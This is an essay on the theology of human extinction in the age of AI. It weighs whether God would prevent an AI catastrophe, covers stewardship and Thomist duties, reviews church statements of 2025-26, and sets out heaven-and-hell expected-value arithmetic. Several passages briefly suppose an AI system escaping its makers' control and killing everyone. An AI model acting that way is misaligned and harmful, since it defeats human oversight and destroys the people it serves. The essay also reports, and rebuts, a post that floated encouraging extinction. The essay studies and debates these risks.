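*God's Love Isn't Neat and Tidy*, a review in Christianity Today, argues that Oord is inconsistent in believing that God could raise Jesus from the dead but that a sick person's cells can resist God's healing. The reviewer doubts that such a God can give lasting hope that all will be well. Human extinction would make this problem worse. If God needs the cooperation of creatures to raise the dead, no living people would be left to give it. If he can raise the dead without it, it is hard to see why he needs it to save the living.

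The theologian Howard Snyder objects that Oord assumes the problem of evil must have an answer that human beings find reasonable. Sceptical theists reject that assumption. Grössl accepts something close to it, because he thinks people can in principle understand God's intentions. Anyone who expects God to rescue humanity because he is loving has to side with Grössl, since that expectation depends on knowing roughly what a loving God would do.

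### Genocides, plagues and extinction

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the Nazis murdered six million Jews in the twentieth. If God permitted those, it is not obvious why he would prevent extinction.

James Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a much greater one between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants. Burton worries that researchers draw too sharp a line between catastrophes that end humanity and those that do not, and so pay too little attention to how either kind comes about.

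Parfit compares a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill about 80 million more. A God who let nearly eight billion people die and stepped in only to save the last 80 million would evidently care more about the continuation of the species than about the people in it. A believer can avoid this conclusion by saying that God has a plan for history which needs humanity to continue. That plan would give God a reason to prevent extinction, but it offers little reassurance to anyone in the 99%.

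The theologians Philip Clayton and Steven Knapp doubt that God could intervene only occasionally. Evolutionary Theodicy's *A problem in the theology of providence* explains their "Not Even Once" principle. If God had prevented the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, they argue, he would have had a duty to intervene whenever a creature's well-being was threatened. This seems too strong. A government can send troops when a whole province floods and leave a burst pipe to the householder. God could likewise have a rule of intervening only when humanity was about to end, which would not oblige him to prevent tsunamis. Christians who believe that God raised Jesus also think that he has intervened at least once.

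Our species' history does not show whether God has such a rule. Evolutionary Theodicy asks whether he would have let *Homo sapiens* die out about 70,000 years ago, when some geneticists think the population fell very low, and calls the question unanswerable. On Grössl's account, God could have helped more easily then because he had fewer free people to work around. But humanity's survival is again very weak evidence that he helped. Other kinds of human did die out, including the small people of the Indonesian island of Flores, around 50,000 years ago. Believers who think only our species bears God's image will not regard that as a precedent.

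### God's purpose in creation

Human extinction would not necessarily defeat God's reason for making the world, though a believer might say that it would and that God will therefore prevent it. In *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021), Riedener argues that if humanity destroyed itself, it would fail completely to fulfil its God-given nature. But God could still complete his purposes by raising the dead, as Baker thought.

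God might also have other rational creatures. Evolutionary Theodicy describes the view of the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris that advanced intelligence was very likely to evolve, because similar abilities have appeared many times in separate lines of descent. Riedener cites an estimate that the earth will stay habitable for another 1.75 billion years, which would leave time for intelligence to evolve again. Stephen Jay Gould, however, thought that evolution would take a completely different course if it started over. Even if Conway Morris is right, Christians are unlikely to regard another intelligent species as a replacement for humanity, because they believe that God became a human being.

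Extinction would cut God's purpose short but might not defeat it. Nobody new would be born, and whatever God meant later generations to do would remain undone. How bad that would be depends partly on how valuable life after death is. But the more confident a believer is that the resurrection will put everything right, the harder it is for her to argue that God must prevent extinction to save his plan.

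### What each reply implies about rescue from AI

The replies lead to different expectations about what God would do if an AI system were about to kill everyone.

| Reply | Could God stop it without human help? | Reason to expect that he would |
|---|---|---|
| Free-will defence | Yes | Weak where he would have to override a choice, stronger where he could disable a machine |
| Soul-making | Yes | Fair for extinction, weak for disasters that leave survivors |
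| Sceptical theism | Yes | None from his goodness alone, either way |
| Open theism, stricter form | Only by taking back the freedom he gave | None, except through people |
| Open theism, looser form | Yes | Some, but past genocides count against it |
| Process theology | No | None, except through people |

None of these replies gives a believer grounds for certainty, and several give her no reason to lower her estimate of the danger.

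The process theologian and the stricter open theist would expect any rescue to come through ordinary human caution. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. A believer can see God's prompting in his decision, but the event doesn't settle whether it was that or good judgment alone. Petrov had several minutes to decide and a telephone to report his decision. An AI that had already escaped its makers might leave nobody able to hesitate, so on these views God would have to persuade people before they released it.

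## Stewardship and the duty to prevent extinction

People can ask what God expects them to do about the risk of extinction without knowing whether he would prevent it. Christians most often appeal to stewardship, the idea that humans hold the earth in trust from God and are accountable to him for it. Muslims find a similar duty in the Qur'an's account of humanity as God's deputy.

### From dominion to stewardship

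In Genesis 1:26-28 God makes human beings in his image, tells them to fill the earth and subdue it, and gives them dominion over the animals. The Hebrew verbs are forceful. Elsewhere biblical writers use the word for "subdue" to describe conquering a country, and the word for "have dominion" to describe a king ruling among his enemies. The language is gentler in Genesis 2:15, where God puts Adam in the garden to till it and keep it. The Hebrew verbs there can also mean "serve" and "guard."

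Christians developed the idea of stewardship by reading these two passages, neither of which contains the word "steward", alongside others. In Leviticus, God forbids the Israelites to sell land permanently because it belongs to him and they are his tenants. Jesus tells parables about servants who manage a master's property while he is away. Calvin, commenting on the verse about the garden, wrote that a landowner should hand on his field in at least as good a state as he received it, and that everyone should regard himself as God's steward in all he possesses. In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale compared humanity to a bailiff running God's farm.

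Stewardship became the usual Christian word for humanity's place in nature only in the twentieth century. The historian Lynn White argued in 1967 that the biblical idea of dominion encouraged Christians to exploit the earth, and many Christians replied that dominion had always meant care. The philosopher John Passmore looked for earlier Christians who had taught this and found few.

The doctrine is vague about what a steward should do. The Laudato Si' Research Institute's *Religion, Theology and Climate Change* reports a study of six British Christian organisations, based on 319 survey responses and 62 interviews, in which participants saw themselves in one of two roles. "Climate stewards" changed how they lived and how their churches ran, while "climate prophets" criticised the political system and protested. Some participants worried that lifestyle changes were too little, too late. That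 worry applies more strongly to AI, because changes at home can halve a household's emissions but have almost no effect on how a laboratory trains its models.

### Creation care and the Cornwall Alliance

Christians have argued most about stewardship in connection with climate change. Supporters of what many evangelicals call "creation care" think people can seriously damage the earth and must restrain themselves. In 2006 a group of 86 American evangelical leaders called for laws to cut carbon emissions, arguing that warming would hurt the poor most. Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that dominion does not give people absolute power over other creatures.

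The Cornwall Alliance, an American network of mostly evangelical scholars led by the theologian Calvin Beisner, also claims to teach stewardship. Its 2009 declaration on global warming described the earth and its ecosystems as "robust, resilient, self-regulating, and self-correcting" because God designed and faithfully sustains them. Its members infer that a modest rise in carbon dioxide is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, just as a competent architect would not design a house that collapsed when someone leaned on a wall. They add that restricting fossil fuels would keep poor people poor.

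The inference from design is weak even for the climate. A wise designer might build the earth to withstand volcanoes and storms but not everything people could do to it. The geological record also weakens the inference, because huge volcanic eruptions about 252 million years ago released enough carbon dioxide to help kill most species in the sea.

The inference fails altogether for AI, because God did not design the machines. God may have made soils and oceans resilient, but an AI system has only the safeguards its developers manage to give it, and they do not fully understand what they are making. In his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Vatican, 2026), Pope Leo XIV remarks that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, and that much of what goes on inside them is still unknown. An engineered virus is an intermediate case, because on the Alliance's view God designed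 the human immune system, but people could design the virus specifically to defeat it.

The Alliance's argument about cost does apply to AI. Slowing AI could delay new medicines, and the poor might lose the most. Stewardship also does not always favour caution, since in one of Jesus's parables the master condemns the servant who buries his money for fear of losing it. Leo himself accepts that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation.

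Creation care transfers better, because it starts from the idea that people can ruin something that is not theirs. But it doesn't fully explain why human extinction would be wrong. The earth would survive without us, and many wild species would do better. If people owe care only to the earth, then an AI that killed everyone and left the forests standing would have done little damage to what God entrusted to them. One could reply that God wanted someone to tend the garden, so the command to keep it lapses if nobody is left to obey. That is true, but it makes human beings matter mainly as caretakers. A Christian needs another kind of argument to show that extinction would be wrong because of the value of humanity itself.

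### Three arguments from Aquinas

Riedener offers three reasons why human extinction would be wrong, all drawn from Aquinas. He considers only cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no other intelligence takes its place. He also sets aside the fact that the last killings would themselves be wrong, because he wants to know what would be wrong with extinction in particular.

One argument concerns natural law. Aquinas held that God governs the universe by an eternal law, which people know only indirectly, through the inclinations God has given them. Like everything that exists, human beings are inclined to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they are inclined to mate and raise their young, and reason inclines them to know the truth about God. The inclination to mate and raise young makes the survival of the species part of what natural law commands. The duty belongs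 to humanity as a whole, so monks and nuns do not break it by not having children. Riedener says that if humanity wiped itself out, it would fail collectively and in every respect, since people must be alive to flourish in any way, and it would have no chance to try again.

Riedener expects many Christians to reject Aquinas's stricter conclusions about sex and still accept this one. He concedes that some Christians have not accepted it. Paul wished that everyone were celibate as he was, and the Cathars, a medieval movement the church condemned as heretical, thought reproduction evil. Augustine poses a greater difficulty. In a treatise on marriage, he answered the objection that the human race would end if everyone gave up sex by saying that the City of God would fill up sooner and the end of the world would come faster. So he did not think that having no further descendants must be a failure.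 Extinction through a laboratory accident would not result from universal holiness, though, so Augustine's example leaves most of Riedener's argument intact.

Another argument concerns pride. Aquinas thought that people can fall short through sloth or by giving in to their lower appetites, but that the gravest sin is to aim too high and claim powers that belong to God, such as the power to decide who lives and dies. Riedener thinks extinction by our own technology would involve pride in two ways. People would have overestimated their control over what they made, and they would have made a decision about life and death that prevented perhaps millions of billions of lives.

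The first half of this argument is persuasive when applied to AI, because several companies openly aim to build something more capable than any human being. The second half is weaker, because an accident is not a decision, and a developer who works quickly only because she fears a less careful rival seems to act from fear rather than pride. Catholic teaching has also used the same premise, that life and death belong to God, to condemn contraception, so the argument needs a way to avoid that conclusion. Riedener suggests that Christians might defend contraception as they defend killing in self-defence, or say that the command to love oneself and one's partner authorises it.

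The remaining argument is about value. For Aquinas, human beings are the only bodily creatures who can know God, which is why they bear his image and why it was fitting for Christ to become human. Riedener contrasts this with standard utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare. For a utilitarian, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world containing one lizard that enjoys the sun, whereas Aquinas sees a difference of kind. Aquinas also holds that the universe is more perfect for containing every grade of goodness. Extinction would therefore destroy the most valuable part of the material creation, though angels, who have no bodies, would remain.

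This argument is the best of the three because it doesn't depend on a theory of sex or a judgment about anyone's motives. It would be somewhat weaker if there were intelligent creatures on other planets. Riedener notes that the three arguments are independent, so a Christian who doubts one can keep the others. In *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective*, the published version of the paper, he adds that anyone who sees humanity as immensely valuable but fallen and fragile should agree that the risk is pressing, whether or not they believe in God.

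### Good intentions and distant victims

Philosophers trace the doctrine of double effect to Aquinas. It holds that it is always wrong to intend an evil, but that it may be permissible to cause one as a foreseen side effect of something good, as when a man defends himself and his attacker dies. Nobody at an AI company intends to kill everyone, and a developer might say that her aim is to cure diseases and that extinction would be a side effect.

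Riedener calls this objection a non-starter. Someone who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting has a good aim but still does wrong. Aquinas says that a person who kills by accident, without having taken due care, is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. He also holds that a harmful side effect is acceptable only if the harm is in proportion to the good and there is no less harmful way to achieve that good. Riedener argues that racing ahead without safety measures fails both conditions, because extinction is such a great evil and precautions would sacrifice little of the benefit.

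Aquinas seems to count an effect as foreseen only if people know for certain that it will follow, and nobody knows that AI will end humanity. Elsewhere he says that uncertain effects which follow only by accident and seldom do not make an action better or worse. Riedener says in a footnote that this cannot be right, because it's wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they kill someone below only 5% of the time. He is surely correct about the stones, but on this point his case against a 5% risk of extinction rests on modern ideas about probability, while Aquinas's own text tends to support the opposite view.

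A critic could also say that extinction is too remote to concern Christians, whose first duty is to the neighbour in front of them. In Jesus's parable, the Good Samaritan helps the man lying by the road, and Aquinas taught that people should love those closest to them more. Riedener agrees that charity may be partial, but denies that preventing extinction is charity. He regards it as a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, which requires people to refrain from an action rather than to do good. Such duties do not weaken with time, so an action that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month.

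Riedener concludes from this that Christians should prevent extinction even if doing so considerably reduces what they have left for traditional charity. A generous person may choose which charities to support and may fairly stop giving at some point. But nobody can make up for a killing by giving more to the poor, and he says humanity likewise cannot make up for risking its own extinction by doing good elsewhere.

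The same moral theory limits what people may do to prevent extinction. If killing an innocent scientist would lower the risk, a utilitarian would presumably have to kill him, but a follower of Aquinas may not, and in general may not lie or steal to lower the risk either. Riedener thinks these limits make little practical difference, since the main ways to reduce the risk are research, peace and AI safety measures. But the ban on lying matters more in practice than he allows, because it would forbid a campaigner to tell legislators that extinction is certain when she believes it is only possible.

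### Small risks in every technology

If people have a strict duty not to impose any risk of extinction, they might have to give up nearly everything they make, since nobody can prove that a new fertiliser has no chance of leading to extinction.

How much a tiny risk of extinction matters depends on whose lives count. Riedener imagines ten billion people living to a hundred for the next billion years, which comes to 100 million billion lives. If all of them count, a technology with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity carries an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and a careful person would hardly dare to invent anything. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life. Riedener does not rely on adding up future lives, but arguing that extinction is a different kind of loss from any other does not make tiny probabilities easier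 to ignore.

Driving at a sensible speed with working brakes is permissible, even though motorists sometimes kill pedestrians, because the driver takes due care. The duty not to risk extinction must likewise permit some risk, but only for a good enough reason and with reasonable precautions. This is less strict than Riedener's words suggest, because it brings back some weighing of harms against benefits. However, his own conditions for accepting a side effect already include such weighing.

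Physicists have met this standard. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started operating in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. The physicists who reviewed the question pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the earth or the stars. AI developers have no such reassurance. Even if Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, AI has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone within ten years, a risk that no regulator would accept from a power station.

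The developers' claim that humanity needs advanced AI to survive other dangers does not easily excuse them. Natural disasters are too unlikely to cause our extinction to justify much risk from AI. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests that our risk of extinction from natural causes is about one in 10,000 per century. Engineered diseases are a better reason to build advanced AI, though AI could also make them easier to design.

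Riedener's 2021 claim that precautions require little sacrifice is also less secure now. It still holds for testing, but a long pause in development would delay useful medicines, and some patients would die waiting. His distinction between kinds of duty helps here, since delaying a cure is a failure to help, whereas releasing a machine that kills people does harm, which is worse on most Christian accounts.

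The most serious weakness comes from Riedener's deliberate choice to ask what humanity as a whole ought to do, rather than what each person ought to do. Negative duties bind the people who would do the harm. An engineer who releases a dangerous system breaks one, but a nurse who never thinks about AI doesn't. If she gives money to AI safety research, she is protecting people from what others might do, which looks much more like charity. So Riedener has a strong argument about what AI companies may do, and a much weaker one that ordinary Christians should fund research on extinction before disaster relief. Voters share some responsibility for what their governments allow, but a small share of a strict duty can't take up most of a person's giving.

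### Replacement by machines

Riedener leaves open what to think if people turned themselves into machines or left the world to more intelligent machines. He asks whether humanity would then have failed in its purpose by not preserving the species, or fulfilled it by perfecting its ingenuity, and whether a universe with a more perfect form of reason might be better. He borrows Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which concerns the survival of intelligent life that began on earth. By that definition, replacing humans with machines need not be an existential catastrophe.

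The Vatican has answered more firmly. Leo writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", and warns that people who see human beings as something to be surpassed will find it easier to regard some lives as less worthy. He holds that AI systems have no experiences or conscience and do not understand what they produce. *Antiqua et Nova* (Vatican, 2025), a note issued by two Vatican departments with Pope Francis's approval, takes the same view. It adds that even an artificial general intelligence that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions. The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, also discusses transhumanism and posthumanism in *Quo vadis, humanitas* (Vatican, 2026).

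If the Vatican is right about machines, then by the argument from value a planet run by brilliant computers would be as great a loss as an empty one, because it would contain nothing in God's image. But Leo also says that scientists do not yet know how these systems work inside, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence about what the systems lack. His confidence comes from the Christian teaching that a human being is a unity of body and soul, so a reader who does not accept this teaching may want more evidence.

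If machines could know and love God, the argument from value would lose most of its force, though Christians would still give weight to God's having become human. The argument from pride would still apply if the machines, or their makers, killed the people they replaced. The hardest case would be a gradual replacement over centuries, with everyone's consent and nobody killed. Only the natural-law argument clearly counts against that, though none of the warnings of 2026 describe such a case.

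### What churches and religious leaders have said

The fullest official statements come from the Catholic Church. After discussing weapons that choose their own targets, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and says that this danger deserves serious attention. The next paragraph calls misuse by malicious people the more immediate and pressing concern. The Vatican then urges people to oppose any technology that inherently threatens human life, so that humanity does not spiral into self-destruction. These paragraphs do not suggest that God has ruled out humanity's destruction.

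In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on AI, and Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who had also signed the letter to President Trump that May. Both signed as individuals, so the statement is not church teaching. But it lists "human extinction" among the dangers, and neither man seems to have thought that his faith made the phrase meaningless.

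In his May 2026 encyclical, Leo asks for independent oversight and for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He also says that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from military and commercial competition. That September the Vatican's top diplomat, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, said that "the future of humanity is really at stake", according to Cyprus Mail's *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026). In the same report, Benanti compares the Vatican's warnings about AI to the popes' long campaign for nuclear disarmament.

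On 28 September, flying home from France, Pope Leo told reporters that experts' fears about AI were not "fake news". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) treats this as an apparent rebuke to Trump, who had dismissed such fears. The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) adds that the pope was not panicking and slept at night, and that a Vatican commission is studying how to prevent AI from destroying humanity.

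The American bishops have concentrated on more immediate problems than extinction. Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning* reports that their conference set up an AI task force on 16 September 2026, and that more than a dozen bishops went to Congress to ask for safety rules and protection for children online. *U.S. Bishops' Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (USCCB, 2026) presents the conference's meeting with technology companies as a response to Pope Leo's appeal for shared responsibility. In November the bishops added a rule against investing in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, according to Mint's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*. Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'* covers a recorded discussion that four of the bishops released at the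 end of that month.

That phrase points to a limit in much of this teaching. In *Antiqua et Nova* the Vatican calls AI, like any tool, an extension of human power, which helps explain why it treats misuse as a greater concern than loss of control. Archbishop Paul Coakley, the president of the American conference, said in November that AI is "ours to guide and correct". Stewardship requires humans to guide and correct AI, but Christiano and Hubinger doubt that they can.

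## How bad extinction would be if there is an afterlife

Riedener's argument from the value of humanity does not depend on how many people there will be. Secular philosophers who think extinction is uniquely bad usually count future people, because extinction would prevent every life that might have followed. If heaven and hell exist, that count changes considerably.

### Counting future lives

The billion-year future that Riedener imagines contains 100 million billion lives, or 10¹⁷. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would therefore save a billion lives on average. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should put all their efforts into reducing such risks.

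Not all secular philosophers reason this way. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts those who want more flourishing lives with those who want to conserve humanity as something already valuable. The arithmetic also assumes that future lives will be good, and the Sentience Institute, an American research group, points out that the priority of preventing extinction depends on an assumption about the expected value of the future. Secular critics doubt that assumption because of war, poverty and cruelty to animals. A Christian who thinks some of those future people will go to hell has a further reason to examine it.

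### What the dead and the unborn would lose

If people survive death, those killed in an extinction would lose perhaps forty years of earthly life on average but would still exist. People who were never conceived would have neither an earthly life nor an eternal one. On that view, far more is at stake in each missing person than a secular philosopher supposes, because the good is an eternity with God and not just a hundred years of life.

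How bad extinction would be depends on when souls begin. Most Christians think that God creates each soul at conception or later. But according to a saying in the Talmud, the Messiah will not come until all the souls in a heavenly storehouse have been born, and Latter-day Saints believe that everyone lived with God as a spirit before birth. If souls do exist before birth, extinction would leave some waiting for bodies, though God might find another way to provide them.

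Thing of Things points out that for Christians the end of humanity as we know it isn't the destruction of all value, because it begins a world to come of "literally infinite goodness". That fairly describes what Christians expect, but extinction could still be a loss, because the world to come could have had more people in it if humanity had survived longer.

### Adding up heaven and hell

Suppose that preventing extinction would lead to N more people, that a share p of them would be damned, that heaven is worth H to each person who goes there, and that hell costs D to each person who goes there. Earthly happiness is too small beside these to matter. The expected value of the extra people is then:

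N[(1 − p)H − pD]

The average value of an extra person is positive when p, the share of people who are damned, is less than H/(H + D), where H is how good heaven is and D is how bad hell is. If hell is as bad as heaven is good, the future is worth having as long as fewer than half of its people are damned. If hell is nine times as bad as heaven is good, the limit falls to a tenth. The table gives the value of each extra person, counting heaven as 1.

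| Share damned | Hell as bad as heaven is good | Hell nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Half | 0 | −4 |
| Two-thirds | −0.33 | −5.67 |

N affects the size of the total but not its sign. If a tenth of people are damned, Riedener's billion lives would add 900 million people to heaven and 100 million to hell. Even if only one person in a million were damned, his full future of 10¹⁷ lives would put 100 billion people in hell, roughly as many as have ever lived.

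The formula treats people as interchangeable amounts of happiness and misery, and many Christians will reject it for that reason. Riedener himself suspects that Christian charity is more about "making people happy than about making happy people". If so, nobody has a duty of charity to bring the 10¹⁷ people into existence, and the good they would enjoy in heaven does not count in favour of preventing extinction. But many people who accept this also think it wrong to create someone who will be miserable. Anyone who holds both views must drop H from the sum and keep D, which makes the result negative whenever p is above zero.

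### Infinite heaven, infinite hell

Christians have usually believed that heaven and hell are endless, which suggests that H and D are infinite. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal relied on an infinite heaven in his wager, which argues that it is rational to bet on God because the prize outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the prize is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* notes that the infinite prize outweighs everything else only if there is no opposing infinity.

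If both H and D are infinite, the formula becomes infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value. For example, removing all the even numbers from the positive whole numbers leaves infinitely many, but removing every number above five leaves only five, even though both remove infinitely many numbers.

Treating heaven as infinitely valuable causes a problem even without a hell. In ordinary infinite arithmetic, twice infinity is still infinity, so a heaven with one person in it would have as much value as a heaven with 10¹⁷. Christians believe that some people are already saved, so extinction tomorrow would not reduce heaven's total value. That cannot be right, because by the same reasoning it would not matter whether a missionary saved one person or a whole city.

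In the slides for a talk, *Great Expectations*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio compare two gambles. One has a 90% chance of an infinite good and a 10% chance of an equal infinite evil, and the other has an even chance of each. Any sensible person prefers the first, but standard theory cannot rank them because both expected values are undefined. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) instead uses the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that people can add, subtract and halve like ordinary ones. If heaven is worth the surreal number ω and hell is worth −ω, the expected value of a future with N people, a fraction p of them damned, is N(1 − 2p)ω. This is positive if fewer than half are damned, as in the finite case, and a heaven with more people in it is better.

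Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, uses a different extended number system, the hyperreals. Among other problems, he addresses one raised by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Pascal seems to have thought that nothing finite could make salvation better, but a half chance of salvation ought to be worse than certainty of it. If salvation has ordinary infinite value, neither adding a finite good nor halving its probability changes the expected value. Surreal and hyperreal numbers make the half chance worse, but they also make salvation plus a small finite good slightly better than salvation alone, which is a minor drawback.

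Another solution avoids infinite numbers. Economists sometimes compare two endless futures by adding up the value in each, year by year, and seeing which total eventually stays ahead. If a year in heaven is always as good as a year in hell is bad, the future with more people stays ahead if fewer than half are damned and falls behind if more than half are.

All these methods make a meaningless sum meaningful, but the believer still has to decide how bad hell is and how many people will go there. If hell were infinitely many times as bad as heaven is good, for example with a value of −ω² where heaven's is ω, the total would be negative even if only one person in a trillion were damned.

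### How many will be saved

In Luke's gospel, someone asks Jesus whether only a few people will be saved. Jesus tells his hearers to strive to enter by the narrow door and does not say how many will be saved. Elsewhere he says that few find the way to life, while in Revelation John sees a crowd in heaven that nobody could count.

If God saves everyone, p is zero and the value is NH. On this calculation, universalists have the strongest reason to regret extinction, because everyone whose conception it prevents would have gone to heaven. Universalism is a minority view. *'Hell? Yes!'* (Rooney 2024) defends the possibility of damnation against arguments that it could never be a person's own fault.

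If the damned cease to exist, D is zero, because they lose heaven but do not suffer for ever. Adding people then never makes the total worse. Some Jewish and Muslim teaching also gives hell less weight in the total. The Mishnah, the earliest collection of rabbinic law, limits the punishment of the wicked to twelve months, though the Talmud makes exceptions. Most Sunnis believe that Muslims who go to hell will eventually leave it.

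The fate of people who never hear the gospel may matter most. Exclusivists think only those who believe in Christ are saved, while inclusivists think God also saves some who do not know him. About a third of people alive today are Christians. If nobody else were saved and the proportion never changed, two-thirds of future people would be damned, and the table shows a loss even if hell is only as bad as heaven is good. Inclusivists can appeal to Gregory of Nazianzus, a fourth-century bishop who said that his father, a late convert, had belonged to the church before he joined it. According to the Catholic website Postliberal Order, Gregory's words imply that good and devout people outside the church can be saved through it. Nobody can estimate how many people that would include.

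Calvinists believe that God has chosen whom to save. The Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Calvinist belief, calls their number "so certain and definite" that nobody can increase or reduce it. If some of the elect are still unborn, humanity cannot die out before their birth, which gives Calvinists another argument for the guarantee view. Once the last of them had been born, any further children would be damned, so humanity's survival would only add to the number in hell. That may be why Augustine could welcome the City of God filling up sooner.

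A Calvinist can avoid this odd result by saying that God took all of history into account when he fixed the number, including the people who would prevent a disaster. The number is then certain, but it might have been smaller if God had planned a shorter history. Christians reason the same way about Paul's shipwreck.

A doctrine of election also makes it harder to explain why anyone is damned. Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, says that Christian philosophers usually explain hell by God's justice or human freedom, and argues that Augustine's teaching on grace raises problems for both explanations. If God can give grace that nobody will refuse, he decides what p is. A believer who trusts God's goodness may hope that p is small, but she cannot work it out from how people behave.

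God could also replace the people that extinction prevented. *MSLN Reasons to Oppose X-Risks* (2021), a blog post by a theist, suggests that after an extinction God would have to accept the number of people who had already lived, or create another universe and wait for its people to mature morally. The writer thinks neither would suit God unless the extinction came exactly when he would have ended the world anyway. An almighty God could presumably create morally mature people at once, but Christians have to explain why he did not do that the first time, and whatever his reason was, it would seem to apply again.

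### Hell and having children

In 2010 the philosopher Kenneth Himma argued that if only believers in the right religion are saved, and everyone else suffers in hell for ever, it is wrong to have children, because each child runs a substantial risk of endless torment. If everyone agreed with him and stopped having children, humanity would die out within about a century without anyone being killed.

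*Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* retraces the debate that followed. Shaun Bawulski replied that believing parents influence what their children believe, so the risk to their own child may be low. This is a reasonable answer for one couple, but it helps little in judging the risk to the species. Parents can teach their children and perhaps their grandchildren, but Riedener's future contains ten million generations of a century each.

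Himma answered that nobody should play Russian roulette with a child, even at good odds. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* turns this into a decision rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In its example, a child in heaven counts as 1,000, a child in hell as −1,000, and having no child as −10, for the parents' disappointment. The worst outcome of having a child is −1,000, compared with −10 for not having one, so maximin forbids having a child. The conclusion no longer depends on believing that most people are damned, because any chance of hell is enough.

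The weakness of the argument is that maximin ignores probability. It would forbid a couple to have a child even if the chance of hell were one in a trillion and heaven were otherwise certain. The paper defends the rule on the ground that nobody knows the odds, but a couple who cannot give an exact figure may still reasonably think that one outcome is much more likely than the other. The paper concludes only that believers must either give up this picture of hell or accept that they should stop having children.

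Followers of Aquinas can object that existing is always better than not existing, even in hell, because whatever exists has some goodness. The paper answers by imagining that God offered the damned a choice between endless torment and annihilation. It would be strange to call them irrational for choosing annihilation. Aquinas would probably have agreed, since in a passage that his followers later added to the *Summa*, he says that not existing is better for the damned than existing in misery, and he cites Jesus's words that it would have been better for Judas if he had not been born.

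Bawulski's better objection is that if God creates each soul, and it is wrong to create someone who might be damned, then God must either save everyone or do wrong. Himma replied that different moral principles may apply to God. That is possible, but most believers think God takes part in the birth of each child, so they have reason to suppose he considers the birth worth the risk. Many Christians don't weigh the risk at all. When the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer asked whether people should go on having children, a reply in Christianity Today said that Christians have them to obey God's command in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply, even though those children would be sinners in a world that would not steadily improve.

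### Hell as a risk of extreme suffering

Researchers use the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. Secular writers worry, for example, about vast numbers of suffering digital minds. A few Christians, some connected with effective altruism, have pointed out that hell would be a much worse case.

*s risk for christians*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Christians should give the risk of hell priority over the usual threats to humanity. It suggests evangelism, prayer and theological research, and also encouraging extinction so that fewer people face eternal torment. The post may not be wholly serious, and some replies are clearly jokes, but the formula does support encouraging extinction if p is high and nothing else counts.

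The rule against killing innocent people for a good result limits what Christians may do to prevent extinction, and it also forbids them to cause it, whatever the figures are. Even someone who ignored that rule would have to consider that killing everyone now alive would end any chance they had to repent. She also could not be confident that p is high, since theologians have disagreed about it for two thousand years, and it would be unwise to act irreversibly under such uncertainty.

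One commenter said that in some theologies, such as Calvinism, nobody can affect how many people are damned. Another, who grew up in a Calvinist church, recalled that its members evangelised eagerly anyway, because they wanted to share good news and believed that God works through people.

In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, Eric Sampson, a philosopher at Purdue University, addresses secular readers. He defines a "religious catastrophe" as trillions of people going to hell for rejecting the true God or religion. He argues that this would be worse than any extinction, since extinction is only finitely bad. He also thinks it is about as likely as the disasters that longtermists already try to prevent. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. Sampson concludes that they should either spend money on preventing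 religious catastrophe, for instance by supporting missionaries, or stop spending it on reducing the risks from nuclear war and AI.

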